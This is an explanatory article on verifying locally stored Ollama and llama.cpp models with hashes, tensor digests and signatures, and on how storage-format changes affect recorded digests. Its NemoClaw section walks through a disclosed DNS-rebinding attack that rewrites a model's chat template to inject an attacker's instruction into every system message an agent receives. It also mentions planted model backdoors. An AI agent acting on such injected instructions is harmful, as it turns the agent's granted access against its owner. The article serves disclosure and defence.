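When someone edits an Ollama manifest by hand, the storage package hashes the new version and saves a copy as a blob so that later lookups succeed, according to pkg.go.dev. This is convenient for people who edit their own models, but it means that Ollama doesn't require a manifest to match its earlier digest.

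The package also has an import function that computes a digest of the data it receives and stores the data under that digest. The documentation warns programmers not to use it for untrusted data from a network, because the function has no expected digest to check the data against. A malicious file imported this way would still be stored under the correct digest for its contents.

The value of a match therefore depends on where the user got the expected digest.

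| Source of the expected digest | What a match shows | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The blob's file name or the local manifest | The stored files agree with each other | Someone changed the blob and the manifest together |
| The hub, at the time of the check | The local file is the one the hub now lists | Someone changed the file on the hub before the user downloaded it |
| The user's own note from an earlier test | The file is the one the user tested | The test missed a problem, or someone changed the note |
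| The publisher's website | The file is the one the publisher announced | The publisher released a bad file, or someone changed the website |

The file name is enough to detect accidental damage, since a failing disk won't also rewrite the manifest to match the damaged file. Detecting deliberate changes requires an expected digest from somewhere the attacker couldn't write to, such as a note on another device. If no such record exists, a signature on the digest can help.

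For an Ollama model, the note should list the digests of the manifest and all the blobs, so the user can later tell which piece has changed.

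## Who can change a model after it has been downloaded?

Other programs on the computer can change a model after it has been downloaded, and so can strangers who reach the runtime over a network. A digest check at download time can't detect later changes, and runtimes generally don't repeat the check when they load the model. Researchers have also altered a model in a graphics card's memory without changing the file.

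### Programs with write access

On a laptop, any program running under the user's account can usually write to Ollama's model folder. A malicious Python package could edit a chat template there, and so could an AI agent with shell access, even if the agent runs on that same model.

Software with that much access can steal passwords directly, but an attacker might still use it to change a model because the change can outlast the software. If a virus scanner deletes the malicious package, the altered template stays in the store.

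When Ollama runs as a Linux system service, its own account owns the model files, so other ordinary users can't edit them directly. They can still change the files through Ollama, which accepts requests from any program on the computer and carries them out with its own permissions.

### Requests from a web page

Programs send requests to Ollama through a local web interface on port 11434. The interface has no login, so anyone who can reach it can list, download, create and delete models. By default, Ollama listens only on 127.0.0.1, an address that always means "this computer".

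A web page open in a browser on the same computer could try to send requests to Ollama. Itach and Luz (2026), in *Drive-By Agent Hijacking*, describe two checks meant to stop this. One looks at which website a request came from. The other rejects the request unless the browser reached Ollama using a recognised local name such as "localhost".

The second check guards against *DNS rebinding*. An attacker's domain first points to the attacker's server, which delivers a web page. The attacker then changes the domain's address to 127.0.0.1. The browser identifies the site by its domain name, so it treats Ollama as part of the attacker's site and lets the page communicate with it. The first check passes because the page and the server appear to share a domain, but the second check rejects the request because that domain isn't a local name.

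The security firm NCC Group described this attack on Ollama in 2024 as CVE-2024-28224. Ollama had fixed it in version 0.1.29 on 14 March of that year, according to The Hacker News' *A Malicious Webpage Could Poison Your Local AI Model Behind NVIDIA NemoClaw* (2026). But Ollama skips the name check whenever it listens on any address other than the local one.

### The NemoClaw flaw

NVIDIA released NemoClaw in March 2026 as a safer way to run AI agents such as OpenClaw. It puts the agent in a sandbox inside a Docker container and can use Ollama, outside the container, to run the model. A container can't normally reach 127.0.0.1 on the host computer, so NemoClaw started Ollama on 0.0.0.0, which made it listen on every network connection the computer has. This also turned off the name check. The installer displayed a message that Ollama was on "localhost".

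Itach and Luz, of Oasis Security, disclosed the consequences of the flaw, now CVE-2026-65105, on 25 August 2026. In their demonstration, the victim visits one web page, which uses DNS rebinding to take control of Ollama. Other devices on the same local network could reach Ollama without a web page.

The researchers changed the model's chat template rather than its system prompt, because OpenClaw sends its own system prompt, which replaces the model's. The page reads the existing template, adds an instruction to it and has Ollama create the model again under the same name. From then on, the template adds the attacker's instruction to every system message, including OpenClaw's, even in new conversations. The sandbox doesn't prevent the attack, because the altered model is outside the sandbox and the agent still has whatever access to code and company systems its owner granted.

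Operators can see the change because Ollama shows a model's template to anyone who asks for it, and the attack depends on this access. The main difficulty is that few people ever look. Luz therefore went a bit too far in telling SiliconANGLE that the change sits "one layer beneath anything a guardrail or an operator can see" (*Nvidia NemoClaw flaw let attackers poison the model*, 2026).

### Why every blob still matches

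Hashing the blobs would not have revealed the attack. If someone attacked llama3.2:1b this way by adding 200 characters of plain English to its original 1,429-byte template, Ollama would store the new 1,629-byte template as a new blob, named after its own digest. It would then write a new manifest that lists this digest next to the digest of the unchanged 1.3 GB weights file.

Every blob would still match its name. The only thing that changed is which manifest the name "llama3.2:1b" leads to.

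Itach and Luz report that the model's name, size and metadata look the same after the change. But the ID in `ollama list` should differ, so a user who wrote it down after the first download could spot the change in seconds. Pulling the model again should undo the change, but it might also bring in a newer version.

### Affected versions and the fix

Luz told The Hacker News that NemoClaw 0.0.35 fixed the problem on macOS and Linux. NVIDIA's bulletin lists only Linux versions up to 0.0.25 as affected, according to eSecurity Planet's *NVIDIA Patches High-Severity NemoClaw Flaw After Model-Poisoning Demo* (2026). The researchers tested the full attack on macOS with Firefox, so the bulletin's list of affected platforms looks incomplete. Anyone on a version before 0.0.35 should upgrade.

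The fix keeps Ollama on 127.0.0.1 and puts a *proxy*, a program that passes requests along, in front of it to accept only requests that carry a secret token. The change to the local address came later for setups where Ollama runs on Windows itself and NemoClaw runs in WSL, the Linux environment inside Windows. NVIDIA's *Use a Local Inference Server*, the documentation for version 0.0.35, still had NemoClaw start Ollama on 0.0.0.0 in that setup. By late November 2026, NVIDIA's *Set Up Ollama* described the local address there too. NemoClaw now also sends a test request with an untrusted name and refuses to use a Windows copy of Ollama that accepts the request.

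Upgrading fixes the vulnerability, but nothing in NVIDIA's instructions suggests that it repairs a template someone has already changed. People who ran an affected version should compare their templates with the originals or pull their models again. Nobody had reported a real attack by 25 August.

The official record could mislead people who use its ratings to decide what to patch. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-65105* (2026) gives NVIDIA's severity score as 8.1 out of 10, for leaked information and loss of service. It rates the effect on integrity as "none", even though the demonstration consisted of changing a model.

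### Servers open to the internet

Some people make Ollama reachable from the whole internet, often without meaning to. A stranger can then access the server directly, without using a web page or a trick. On 10 November 2026, the security company Rapid7 scanned 7,675 such servers and found signs of outside access on 4,209 (54.8%). *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren* (Cornelißen, 2026), a German report on the scan, describes what Rapid7 saw in the servers' model lists.

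| Sign in the model list | Servers |
|---|---|
| Marker names that scanners or intruders leave, some containing the server's own address | 3,091 |
| Models loaded from a bare IP address | 1,817 |
| Models loaded through free tunnels or throwaway hubs | 1,721 |
| Names of commercial models such as gpt-4o, probably on small renamed models | 1,190 |
| Encoded paths to files on the server | 55 |

The numbers add up to more than 4,209 because one server can show several signs. Some markers from June were still there in November, so the servers' owners had apparently not looked at the list for five months.

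An entry that the owner can't explain is good evidence that the server ran a stranger's command. If the model came from a stranger's address, the server also connected to that address, so the stranger knows it can make outbound connections. Rapid7 advises owners to treat such a server as compromised.

The signs don't show that anyone altered the models the owner was using, because adding a model called "gpt-4o" leaves the others unchanged. The 45.2% of servers without signs may still have been tampered with, because a NemoClaw-style change adds no name to the list and an intruder can delete entries.

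The figure also doesn't apply to Ollama users in general, most of whom presumably never change the default address. Even the number of open servers is uncertain. SC Media's *Internet-exposed Ollama AI servers widespread* reports a count of 175,000 by SentinelOne and Censys, more than twenty times Rapid7's. Insecurestack's *EU's exposed AI infrastructure* reports that the same search found 1,139 servers in September 2025 and over 25,000 in April 2026, partly because the search engine had become better at recognising them.

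### When the digest was the way in

The encoded file paths on the 55 servers are reminiscent of an older Ollama flaw, CVE-2024-37032, which the security company Wiz discovered and named Probllama. Ollama built file names from the digests in a manifest without checking that they were in the right format. A hostile hub could put a file path in the digest field, and Ollama would then read or write a file outside its model folder. In some setups, this let the attacker run their own code.

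In May 2024, Ollama 0.1.34 fixed a vulnerability caused by using a digest without checking it first. A digest is untrusted input until the program has checked it, but this is easy to overlook because a digest looks like the one part of a download that needs no checking.

On the 55 servers, the paths pointed to password files, cloud credentials and, in ten cases, Ollama's own private key. Cornelißen notes that the paths don't prove that anyone obtained the files. Rapid7 doesn't know which versions the servers ran, and a current version should have refused such paths.

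### Faults in memory

Before a model can answer, the runtime copies its weights into memory, usually the graphics card's. Memory chips store bits as small electric charges arranged in rows. If a program reads certain rows rapidly and repeatedly, charge leaks from the rows next to them, and a stored 0 can become a 1 or the reverse. This technique, called *Rowhammer*, lets a program change data it has no permission to write to.

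Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, were the first to do this on a separate graphics card, an NVIDIA A6000 with 48 GB of GDDR6 memory. They produced only eight bit flips in the four sections of memory they attacked, but a single flip cut the accuracy of each of five image-recognition models by 56% to 80%. In the 16-bit format they attacked, flipping the top bit of the exponent multiplies or divides a number by 65,536, so a weight of 0.05 becomes about 3,277.

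Those numbers don't directly apply to a quantized language model, whose weights are mostly small whole numbers without an exponent. The scales usually have an exponent, so a bit flip there could distort a whole block of weights.

Such an attack changes nothing on disk, so every digest still matches, and reloading the model removes the fault. But the attacker has to run code on the same graphics card, which is realistic on a shared cloud server. On a home computer, an attacker who can already run code could more easily edit the model file instead.

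The 2025 attack also assumed that the card's error-correcting memory (ECC) was off. ECC takes up 6.25% extra memory, stores check bits next to the data and repairs any single flipped bit. NVIDIA recommended it as the main defence, and that was good advice until Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, found a much stronger way to hammer the memory. On four NVIDIA cards with ECC off, they caused between about 72,000 and 377,000 bit flips per gigabyte, compared with 16 in the earlier work.

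With so many flips, some fall close together. ECC can detect two flipped bits in the same small group but can't repair them, and with three it may "correct" the data to a wrong value without warning. On an A6000 with ECC on, Lin and colleagues caused about one unrepairable error an hour, each of which shut the card down until a reset. They also gained higher privileges on the machine despite ECC. ECC is still worth turning on because it repairs most faults, including accidental ones, but it is no longer enough on a server that strangers share.

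### Protecting the local store

The easiest protection is to leave Ollama on 127.0.0.1. Users who aren't sure can check the OLLAMA_HOST setting, which should be absent or contain that address. Ollama's standard Docker example opens the port to other computers, and the common Linux firewall tool ufw doesn't block their access because Docker routes traffic around the firewall. Cornelißen recommends publishing the port as `127.0.0.1:11434:11434` and using Docker 28.0.0 or later, since older versions can still let in computers on the same local network. Other machines that need the model should connect through a VPN or a proxy that requires a login.

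The account that runs the model should be able to read the model files but not write to them. A different account should own the files, because a program can remove the write protection from files it owns. The account that runs the model also shouldn't own or be able to write to the folders, since anyone who can write to a folder can replace a read-only file in it. This is simple to set up with llama.cpp, which only needs to read one GGUF file. Ollama can no longer pull or create models in this setup, so an administrator has to do it and should test that Ollama still starts. The NemoClaw attack would have failed under these restrictions when Ollama tried to save the new template. On a laptop where everything runs under one account, write protection mainly prevents accidental changes.

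Some changes will get past both measures, so the user also needs a record to compare against:

1. After testing a model, hash every file in Ollama's "manifests" folder and save the list on another device.
2. Hash the manifests again every day or week and compare the two complete lists, so that new and missing models show up as well as changed ones.
3. Less often, hash the blobs and compare them with the digests in the manifests.
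4. After each deliberate update, test the model and save a new list.

Hashing the manifests takes a fraction of a second, and hashing the blob of a 17.6 GB model takes about 35 seconds at 500 MB per second. Both checks are necessary because they catch different changes.

| What happened after the download | Do the blobs match their names? | Does the manifest match the saved list? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone edited a blob and kept its name | No | Yes |
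| Someone re-created the model with a new template | Yes | No |
| Someone flipped bits in the graphics card's memory | Yes | Yes |

An intruder who controls the whole computer can also fake the result of the comparison. For an important model, it is safer to shut the computer down occasionally and hash the store from another system, such as one started from a USB stick.

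## What happens to stored models and recorded hashes when the software changes its format?

A saved list of hashes can stop matching after an upgrade even though nobody has tampered with the models. Runtimes sometimes move their model folder, rename the files in it or *re-encode* a model, which means rewriting it with its bytes arranged differently. A hash depends only on a file's contents, so moving or renaming the file doesn't change the hash, but re-encoding does.

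| Change | What it did to stored models | Does the old file digest still match? |
|---|---|---|
| llama.cpp's switch to GGUF, 2023 | Made conversion to a new format necessary | No, the converted file has a new one |
| Ollama 0.1.30, 2024 | Gave the blobs new names | Yes |
| Arch Linux's package of Ollama 0.3.10, 2024 | Left them in a folder that Ollama no longer used | Yes |
| llama.cpp's new cache, March 2026 | Moved them and gave them new names | Yes |
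| Ollama's tensor format, 2025–2026 | Splits an imported model into one file per tensor | No |

Files whose digests match are intact, even if their paths have changed. A changed digest could be the result of a conversion or an attack, and the digest alone isn't enough to tell which.

### A hyphen instead of a colon

Ollama originally named each blob "sha256:" followed by the digest. The colon caused errors when people shared a model folder between Linux and Windows. Version 0.1.30 replaced the colon with a hyphen and renamed existing files automatically, according to Ollama's *v0.1.30* release notes. The files' contents stayed the same, so every recorded digest remained valid.

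Going back to version 0.1.29 took more work because it still looked for the colon. The notes gave Linux and macOS users a command that restores the old names, but it replaces every hyphen in a file's full path, not just the one after "sha256". This works if the home folder is `/home/anna`. If it is `/home/anna-maria`, the command tries to move each blob into a folder under `/home/anna:maria`, which doesn't exist. The moves fail, the blobs keep their new names, and the old version can't find them. No data is lost, and a command that changes only the first hyphen in the file name itself would avoid the problem.

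Few people should need this command today, because 0.1.29 also lacks the fix for the Probllama flaw. But the case shows that developers may automate an upgrade and leave users to reverse it manually.

Colons could also appear in the manifests folder when a hub's address included a port number, as in "localhost:5000". A change proposed in 2024, Ollama's *types/model*, would have replaced that colon with a percent sign and renamed existing folders when the server started. Reviewers expected the change to affect few people, since most use the default hub. One reviewer recommended using the same names on every operating system.

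In the code around that proposal, Ollama first corrected blob names at start-up and then deleted any blobs and manifests it treated as unused. If a renaming step goes wrong and Ollama can't find a manifest, the clean-up could delete the weights that the manifest lists. Setting OLLAMA_NOPRUNE to 1 turns the clean-up off, which is a sensible precaution during an upgrade or while restoring a backup.

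### Models left in an old folder

In September 2024, an Arch Linux user ran `ollama list` and got an empty list. They downloaded several models again before finding out why. The user's report to Arch Linux, *Ollama models location changed without migration*, says that Ollama had kept its models in `/var/lib/ollama/.ollama/models` and now looked in `/var/lib/ollama`. More than 100 GB of models remained in the old folder, where Ollama could neither use nor delete them. The user suspected that the Arch package, rather than Ollama itself, had caused the change.

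The wasted disk space was obvious, but downloading the models again was also risky because a tag may have moved to a version the user had never tested.

Moving the old files into the new folder would have kept the tested versions. Merging two sets of blobs is safe, because intact blobs with the same name have the same contents. But both folders may contain a manifest for the same tag, and copying one over the other decides which version the user gets. It is best to stop Ollama before merging and to save any conflicting manifest under a different tag.

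According to an August 2025 comment on ArchWiki (2025), the package for Ollama 0.10.1 stored models under `/var/lib/ollama`, with a symbolic link there from `/usr/share/ollama`. Such a link lets scripts that use `/usr/share/ollama` keep working.

### llama.cpp's move to the Hugging Face cache

llama.cpp made a larger move in March 2026. It used to keep models downloaded from Hugging Face in its own folder, with names that joined the repository's name and the file's name. It now keeps them in the content-addressed Hugging Face cache.

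janhq's *Sync master with upstream release b8508* (2026), a copy of the llama.cpp source code from 25 March, shows that the program moves the old files when it starts. If the move fails, the program prints a warning and continues. It may then find no stored model and download a new copy.

The function that moves the files receives the user's Hugging Face access token and a setting for working offline, so it probably contacts the hub. It would have a reason to, because the new layout needs a commit hash that the old file names didn't contain. If a publisher has replaced a model since the user downloaded it, the user should check that the function moved the old version, then hash it again.

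A comment in the code also marks the function for later removal. Someone who skips many versions could therefore upgrade to a build that no longer moves anything and end up in the same position as the Arch user.

The news item *Llama.cpp Now Auto-Migrates Model Cache to HuggingFace Directory* reports that users cannot opt out of the move. It warns that scripts and links pointing to the old folder, `~/.cache/llama.cpp/`, can break. If the two folders are on different drives, the move could also fill the system drive.

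Users can choose where llama.cpp stores models by setting an environment variable. It checks LLAMA_CACHE first and then Hugging Face's own variables, such as HF_HUB_CACHE, according to *Where Does llama-cli -hf Save Hugging Face Models by Default* (2026). Someone who set HF_HUB_CACHE years ago for a Python program may therefore find llama.cpp's models there too. The March update also removed the folder's location from llama.cpp's list of cached models, which makes the models slightly harder to find.

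### From GGML to GGUF

llama.cpp went through three file formats before GGUF, and ggml's specification explains why. The original format, GGML, had no version number. GGMF added one, and GGJT aligned the tensors so that a program could read them directly from disk. All three stored a model's settings as a plain list of values, so adding a setting broke existing files. None recorded the model's architecture, so a program couldn't detect that a file held a kind of model it didn't support.

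GGUF gives each setting a name, so developers can add new settings without breaking old files. The format has still changed twice. Version 2 allowed larger counts, and version 3 added support for computers that store the bytes of a number in the opposite order.

After a format change, an old model file may still match its recorded hash but fail to load in a current runtime. Later versions of GGJT used quantization schemes that were incompatible with the earlier ones, and llama.cpp's developers have dropped several quantization types, including Q4_2 and Q4_3.

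Under the GGUF specification, the encoding behind a quantization type such as Q5_K can change while the name stays the same. GGUF files therefore record a separate quantization version, which belongs in the user's notes next to the type.

Users could convert some older files. llama.cpp's *convert pth to ggml* describes a script meant to replace the earlier converters, including those for older GGML formats. The converted file is unlikely to match any published digest, and conversion would preserve any tampering. The user should therefore check the old file before converting it, then record the new file's digest and the converter's version.

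### Editing one field of a GGUF file

A file's digest can also change when its format has not. A GGUF file starts with its metadata and a list of its tensors, followed by padding and then the weights. By default, the weights start at a byte offset that is a multiple of 32.

Suppose the metadata and tensor list in a very small model take up 1,000 bytes, followed by 24 bytes of padding, so the weights start at byte 1,024. If the publisher adds ten characters to the model's description, the metadata and tensor list grow to 1,010 bytes and the padding shrinks to 14. The weights are the same and still start at byte 1,024, and the file is the same length, but its SHA-256 digest is completely different.

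If the publisher adds 30 characters instead, the first part takes up 1,030 bytes and the weights move to byte 1,056. The weights are still unchanged, and so is the tensor list, because it gives each tensor's position relative to the start of the weights.

### One blob per tensor

Ollama has a newer storage format in which editing the metadata leaves the weights' digests unchanged. It saves each tensor as a separate blob and lists them all in the manifest. According to the README of its experimental image generator (Ollama, 2026), Ollama chose this design so that a program can download many tensors at once and two image models with the same text encoder can share the encoder's 400 tensors.

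The README's example is a tensor with 2,560 rows and 9,728 columns, which makes 24,903,680 weights. At two bytes each, they take up 49,807,360 bytes. The blob is 49,807,448 bytes long, or 88 bytes more, because each blob is a small safetensors file with its own header:

- 8 bytes give the length of the text that follows.
- 80 bytes of text give the tensor's type, shape and position. The text itself has 73 characters, and padding fills the rest.
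- The remaining 49,807,360 bytes are the weights.

The digest in the manifest covers all three parts, so it will not match a recorded digest of the bare weights, even if every weight is correct. To check the weights against the recorded digest, the user can hash only the end of the blob, where the weights are stored. On Linux, `tail -c 49807360 blobfile | sha256sum` does this for the example, with the blob's name in place of "blobfile".

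The same method can check an imported model against the publisher's original file. When Ollama imports a safetensors model, it extracts each tensor and adds the new header. Unless the user asks for quantization during the import, the bare weights should stay the same, so their digests should match those of the same tensors in the original. The digests won't match after 8-bit quantization, which changes the weights and shrinks the README's example model from about 31 GB to 15 GB.

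Every tensor is named "data" in the blob's header, and its real name appears only in the manifest. Many layers have tensors of the same type and shape, and an attacker could swap the digests of two of them in the manifest. The model would then use the wrong weights in two places, but every blob would still match its file name and a list of all the blobs' digests would be unchanged. To detect the swap, the user also has to check the manifest.

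Sharing also means that damage to one blob affects every model that uses it. Lists of hashes get much longer too. The README estimates that the headers add about 100 KB to a 13 GB model, which implies roughly 1,100 tensors, whereas the older llama3.2:1b has four blobs.

Some details of the format have already changed. In September 2025, Ollama's description of the manifest put each tensor's name, type and shape in one long text field, but the 2026 README shows them as separate fields. Ollama's developers then rewrote the code that creates such models, according to the change list for a test version of Ollama 0.31.2. For a user who needs the bare weights, reading the header's length from the blob is therefore safer than assuming it is 88 bytes.

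Models stored as a single GGUF blob still work. According to the September description, that form is deprecated but will be supported for "some undefined amount of time".

### A separate digest for each tensor

The same idea works for any file format. Instead of hashing only the whole file, a user can compute a digest for each tensor:

digest of a tensor = SHA-256(name, type, shape, bytes)

All four parts are necessary. Including the name exposes a swap between two tensors. The type determines which numbers the bytes represent. For example, the two-byte hexadecimal value 3F80 is 1.0 in the BF16 number format but 1.875 in F16. The shape matters because the same bytes can form a 2,560 by 9,728 matrix or a 9,728 by 2,560 matrix.

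The program that computes the digest should also put the length of each part before it in the input. Otherwise the shapes 1 by 11 and 11 by 1 would both be hashed as "111", and swapping one for the other wouldn't change the digest. To get a single value for all the weights, the program can sort the tensor digests by tensor name and hash the list.

| Change to a GGUF model | File digest | Tensor digests |
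|---|---|---|
| Someone moves or renames the file | Same | Same |
| The publisher corrects the description | Different | Same |
| Someone replaces the chat template | Different | Same |
| Someone splits the file into several parts | Different | Same |
| Someone changes one weight | Different | One differs |
| Someone swaps two different tensors | Different | Two differ |
| Someone quantizes the model again with other settings | Different | Many differ |

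An investigator could also use tensor digests to find which tensors an attack had changed. The backdoor that Fogel and colleagues put into Qwen3.8-Flash-Next changed six tensors, so six digests would differ from the original's.

Tensor digests are less useful for comparing a GGUF file with the publisher's safetensors files. Quantization changes the bytes, and conversion also changes the tensor names. The tensor called "model.layers.0.mlp.down_proj.weight" in Ollama's example would be "blk.0.ffn_down.weight" under the GGUF convention. Some converters also rearrange the weights. For example, the GGUF specification shows a converter for Falcon, an older model family, that regroups the rows of an attention tensor because the original order was awkward for the GGML library. Even a conversion at full precision can therefore produce different tensor digests.

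### What tensor digests don't cover

Tensor digests cover only the weights. The main danger, shown in the table, is that a poisoned chat template leaves every tensor digest unchanged. A tampered tokenizer or a program hidden after the last tensor also leaves them unchanged.

Some less familiar metadata also affects the model's output. One GGUF field sets how the model represents each token's position. Another, for models divided into specialised parts called experts, sets how many experts process each token. A wrong value in either field could make the model much worse even if every weight is correct.

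NobodyWho's *whats in a gguf* adds that GGUF files can contain *sampling* settings, which control how the runtime picks each token from the model's predictions. One setting specifies the order of the sampling steps, which can greatly affect the result.

Tensor digests therefore work best alongside a digest of the whole file and a readable copy of all its metadata. As long as the file digest matches, the user can ignore the other records. When it changes, the tensor digests show whether the weights are the same, and comparing the old and new metadata shows what the publisher edited. The user needs to look further into a changed template or vocabulary, but not a new licence link.

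### What Ollama 0.30 did to existing models

Ollama 0.30 changed the software that runs most models. GGUF models now run through llama.cpp, according to Ollama's *Improved performance and model support with GGUF* (5 June 2026). The announcement doesn't mention converting stored models or downloading them again.

The code's documentation supports this. The package list in Ollama (2026) for version 0.30.8, released a week later, still includes the content-addressed cache for blobs and manifests. It also shows that Ollama starts llama.cpp's server as a separate program. The upgrade apparently replaced the program that reads the files without changing the files, so digests recorded before the upgrade should still match.

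This conclusion rests partly on what the documents leave out, but anyone with a list of hashes from before the upgrade can test it in a few minutes. Even if the hashes match, the model may give different answers, because a different program can read the same file differently.

Releasebot's *Ollama Release Notes* (2026) covers the more recent versions 0.40.13 to 0.40.17, published between 29 October and 21 November 2026, and mentions no further change to how Ollama stores models.

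### Other programs that read Ollama's folder

Many programs save disk space by reusing models that Ollama has already downloaded. They find the weights by reading Ollama's manifests directly, so they depend on details that Ollama can change at any time.

KwaaiNet 0.3.45, for instance, looks in the manifest for a single layer of the type used for a whole GGUF file. A model stored tensor by tensor has no such layer, so the program stops with the message "No model layer found in manifest". This is inconvenient, but the user at least knows that something is wrong.

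A format change does more harm when it makes software return a wrong answer instead of an error. The library described in Docs.rs' *ollama_file_find* treats the largest piece in the manifest as the model's main file and reports its digest. That piece contains all the weights in a GGUF model, but only one tensor in a model stored by tensor. A program that used this digest to identify a model stored by tensor wouldn't detect changes to the other tensors, and it might treat two different models as the same if they shared the largest tensor.

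KwaaiNet checks only that the blob exists, and ollama_file_find compares the blob's size with the size listed in the manifest. Neither program verifies the weights, so an altered blob of the right size would pass both checks.

A runtime may also load an old copy of a model that an upgrade left behind. Shimmy, for example, searches the Hugging Face cache, Ollama's folder, LM Studio's cache and a local models folder, and automatically offers every GGUF model it finds, so it could serve a version that the user believes they have replaced. After a migration, users can reduce this risk by searching the old location and deleting what they no longer need.

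For important work, it is safer to give such a program its own GGUF file in a fixed folder and record the file's digest. This uses more disk space, but an Ollama upgrade can't affect the file.

### Lists, backups and rollbacks

Most hash lists record a path and a digest for each file. If an upgrade moves the files, a program that checks the list reports each one as missing, as if it had been deleted. A monitoring tool may also report hundreds of unknown new files. If this happens after every upgrade, people learn to dismiss the warnings and could miss a real change.

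For blobs, the solution is to ignore the paths and compare only the two sets of digests, which would have been identical before and after Ollama's change to hyphens. This isn't enough for manifests, because the set of digests could stay the same even if someone pointed a trusted model's name at another model's manifest. The list for manifests should therefore give the model's full name and tag next to each digest.

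llama.cpp's move also affects backups. A backup job that copies only `~/.cache/llama.cpp/` no longer saves the models, and if it also deletes files that have disappeared from the original folder, it will remove the existing backup copies. In the new location, which uses Hugging Face's layout, copying only the "snapshots" folder may save links without the weights. The links are relative, so they keep working if the user copies the model's whole folder, including "blobs".

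Going back to an older version of llama.cpp can also replace a model. The older build looks in the old folder, finds nothing there and downloads the model again. It always requests the "main" branch, so the user might get a newer model with the older program. Starting the old build in offline mode, or giving it the path of a specific file, prevents this.

Users sometimes need to return to an earlier version of the software. In *Nemotron3 super 120Gb on ollama v0.30.x-v0.31.2 is broken*, a thread on NVIDIA's forum, a user reports that a large model kept stopping mid-answer under Ollama 0.30 and 0.31. After the user went back to version 0.24.0, all 20 test requests succeeded.

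With some preparation, an upgrade of Ollama can be reversed without downloading any models:

1. Stop Ollama and copy the whole model folder, with both blobs and manifests, to another drive.
2. Save a list of the blobs' digests and a list of the manifests by model name.
3. Set OLLAMA_NOPRUNE to 1, install the new version and start it.
4. Hash the blobs again and compare the digests without their paths. Then compare the manifests by name.
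5. If a digest has changed, use the copy to compare the tensors and the metadata.
6. Keep the copy until the new version has proved reliable. To go back, stop Ollama, reinstall the old version and restore the entire copy before starting it.

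## What does a signature add to a hash?

A digest can reveal tampering only if the user gets it from somewhere the attacker can't change. Without signatures, the user has to find such a source again for every new file.

A signature ties a digest to a person or organisation. The signer computes it from the digest with a private key, and anyone who has the matching public key can check it. An intruder who takes over the publisher's page without getting the private key can upload a new file and digest, but can't produce a valid signature for them. The user needs to obtain the public key from a reliable source only once, and can then use it to check every later release.

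### How model signing works

The main standard for models comes from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a format that works for any type of model. The full process has five steps:

1. The signing program hashes every file in the model's folder, including the tokenizer and settings.
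2. It lists the digests in a manifest.
3. It signs the manifest and saves the signature in a separate file, so the model files stay as they were.
4. If the publisher uses the signing service Sigstore, the program also records the event in a public log.
5. Before loading the model, the user's software checks the signature, hashes the files again and compares the digests with the manifest.

One signature covers the whole model. The publisher can sign with an ordinary private key, but someone has to guard that key for years. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes an alternative in which the publisher logs in with an existing account and Sigstore issues a certificate linking that identity to a temporary key. The certificate is valid just long enough to sign one model. An entry in Sigstore's log shows that the signing took place while the certificate was valid, so users can still verify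 the model after it expires.

The log only accepts additions, so nobody can quietly remove an entry. This also helps publishers notice when someone else may be using their identity. PyPI's *A tool for signing and verifying ML models* advises signers to watch the log for unexpected entries under their own identity.

For a model signed through Sigstore, the verifier checks the certificate, the manifest's signature and the log entry, according to Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore*. The user also has to state whose signature they expect, because otherwise a valid signature shows only that somebody signed the files.

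Software that checks signatures must also reject unsigned models. Kliukovkin (2026) points out in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* that an attacker who controls the storage can delete the signature. The attacker can also substitute an older model from the same publisher, perhaps one with a known fault, and its signature will still be valid. Kliukovkin therefore recommends checking the signer, the model's name and, where possible, its version.

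Some publishers sign only the weights. Arif and colleagues found that this did not prevent their attack, which changed a script and a settings file. Signing and checking the entire release would have stopped it, but they report that this is rare on open hubs, where people treat templates and settings as things to edit.

Verification can be fast. Kliukovkin downloaded 140 GB of test files to a cloud server in about 37 minutes. Hashing the data as it arrived added less than 0.1% to that time, because the processor could hash faster than the data came in. Reading the files again afterwards to hash them added 53%. These figures exclude the signature check itself, which takes the same time regardless of the model's size.

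### A test on a backdoored model

Fogel and colleagues tested signature checking on the backdoor they had planted in Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. Their verifier first checks the signature on a manifest that lists the digest of every model file. It then hashes the files and rejects the model if any file is missing, extra or different. The verifier accepted the original model and rejected the altered one, flagging exactly the six tensors that the attack changed. Digests of whole files can't show which tensors changed, so the verifier presumably compares the tensors as well.

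The result was predictable, but the test shows the risk of checking only part of a model. The attack did not change the model's memory table, so a verifier that checked only the table would have accepted the backdoored model.

Fogel and colleagues say their verifier can't catch a model that was already malicious when the publisher signed it, a model that an intruder signed after breaking into the publisher's build or signing system, or a change made after the check. They planned to give the code only to their paper's reviewers, but OpenSSF's public tool follows the same basic procedure.

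### Who signs, and who checks

According to Nguyen and colleagues, *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn et al., 2025) argues that models have much the same problem as software packages and proposes the same remedies. These are signing and *provenance attestation*, a signed statement of how a file was made and from what.

Models resemble software packages in many ways. People download both by name from strangers and build new ones on top of old ones. But a programmer can read a package's source code and rebuild the package from it, while nobody can find a backdoor by reading a model's weights, and few outsiders could repeat the training. Someone who checks the signature on a model therefore still has to take more on trust than someone who checks the signature on a package.

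Package signing also has a discouraging history. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) cites a 2016 finding that only about 4% of projects on PyPI, the main site for Python packages, listed a signature. A 2023 study found that many PyPI signatures were poor quality, and users couldn't verify some of them because the public key was missing. Another study that year found a low signing rate on Hugging Face.

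The tools for signing models are newer, with OpenSSF releasing version 1.0 of its signing program in April 2025. The clearest adopter is NVIDIA, which runs a model catalogue called NGC. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, from July 2025, reports that the company had signed all the models it published there since March 2025. However, the security documentation for NVIDIA's AI Enterprise software describes complete coverage of the catalogue as an eventual goal, so users should look for the "Signed" label on the exact version they want.

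NIM, NVIDIA's packaged software for running models, compares checksums automatically, but NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* describes the signature check as a separate manual procedure. The user finds the right version, downloads the model, its signature and NVIDIA's certificate, and runs OpenSSF's program. This verifies a fresh copy of the model. To be sure about the copy NIM loads, a careful user would compare the digests of the two copies.

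Google's model hub, Kaggle, has tried to automate signing. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype that signs each model during upload, using the uploader's Kaggle identity, and then shows whether the signature is valid. As of December 2026, it is unclear whether every Kaggle user has this feature.

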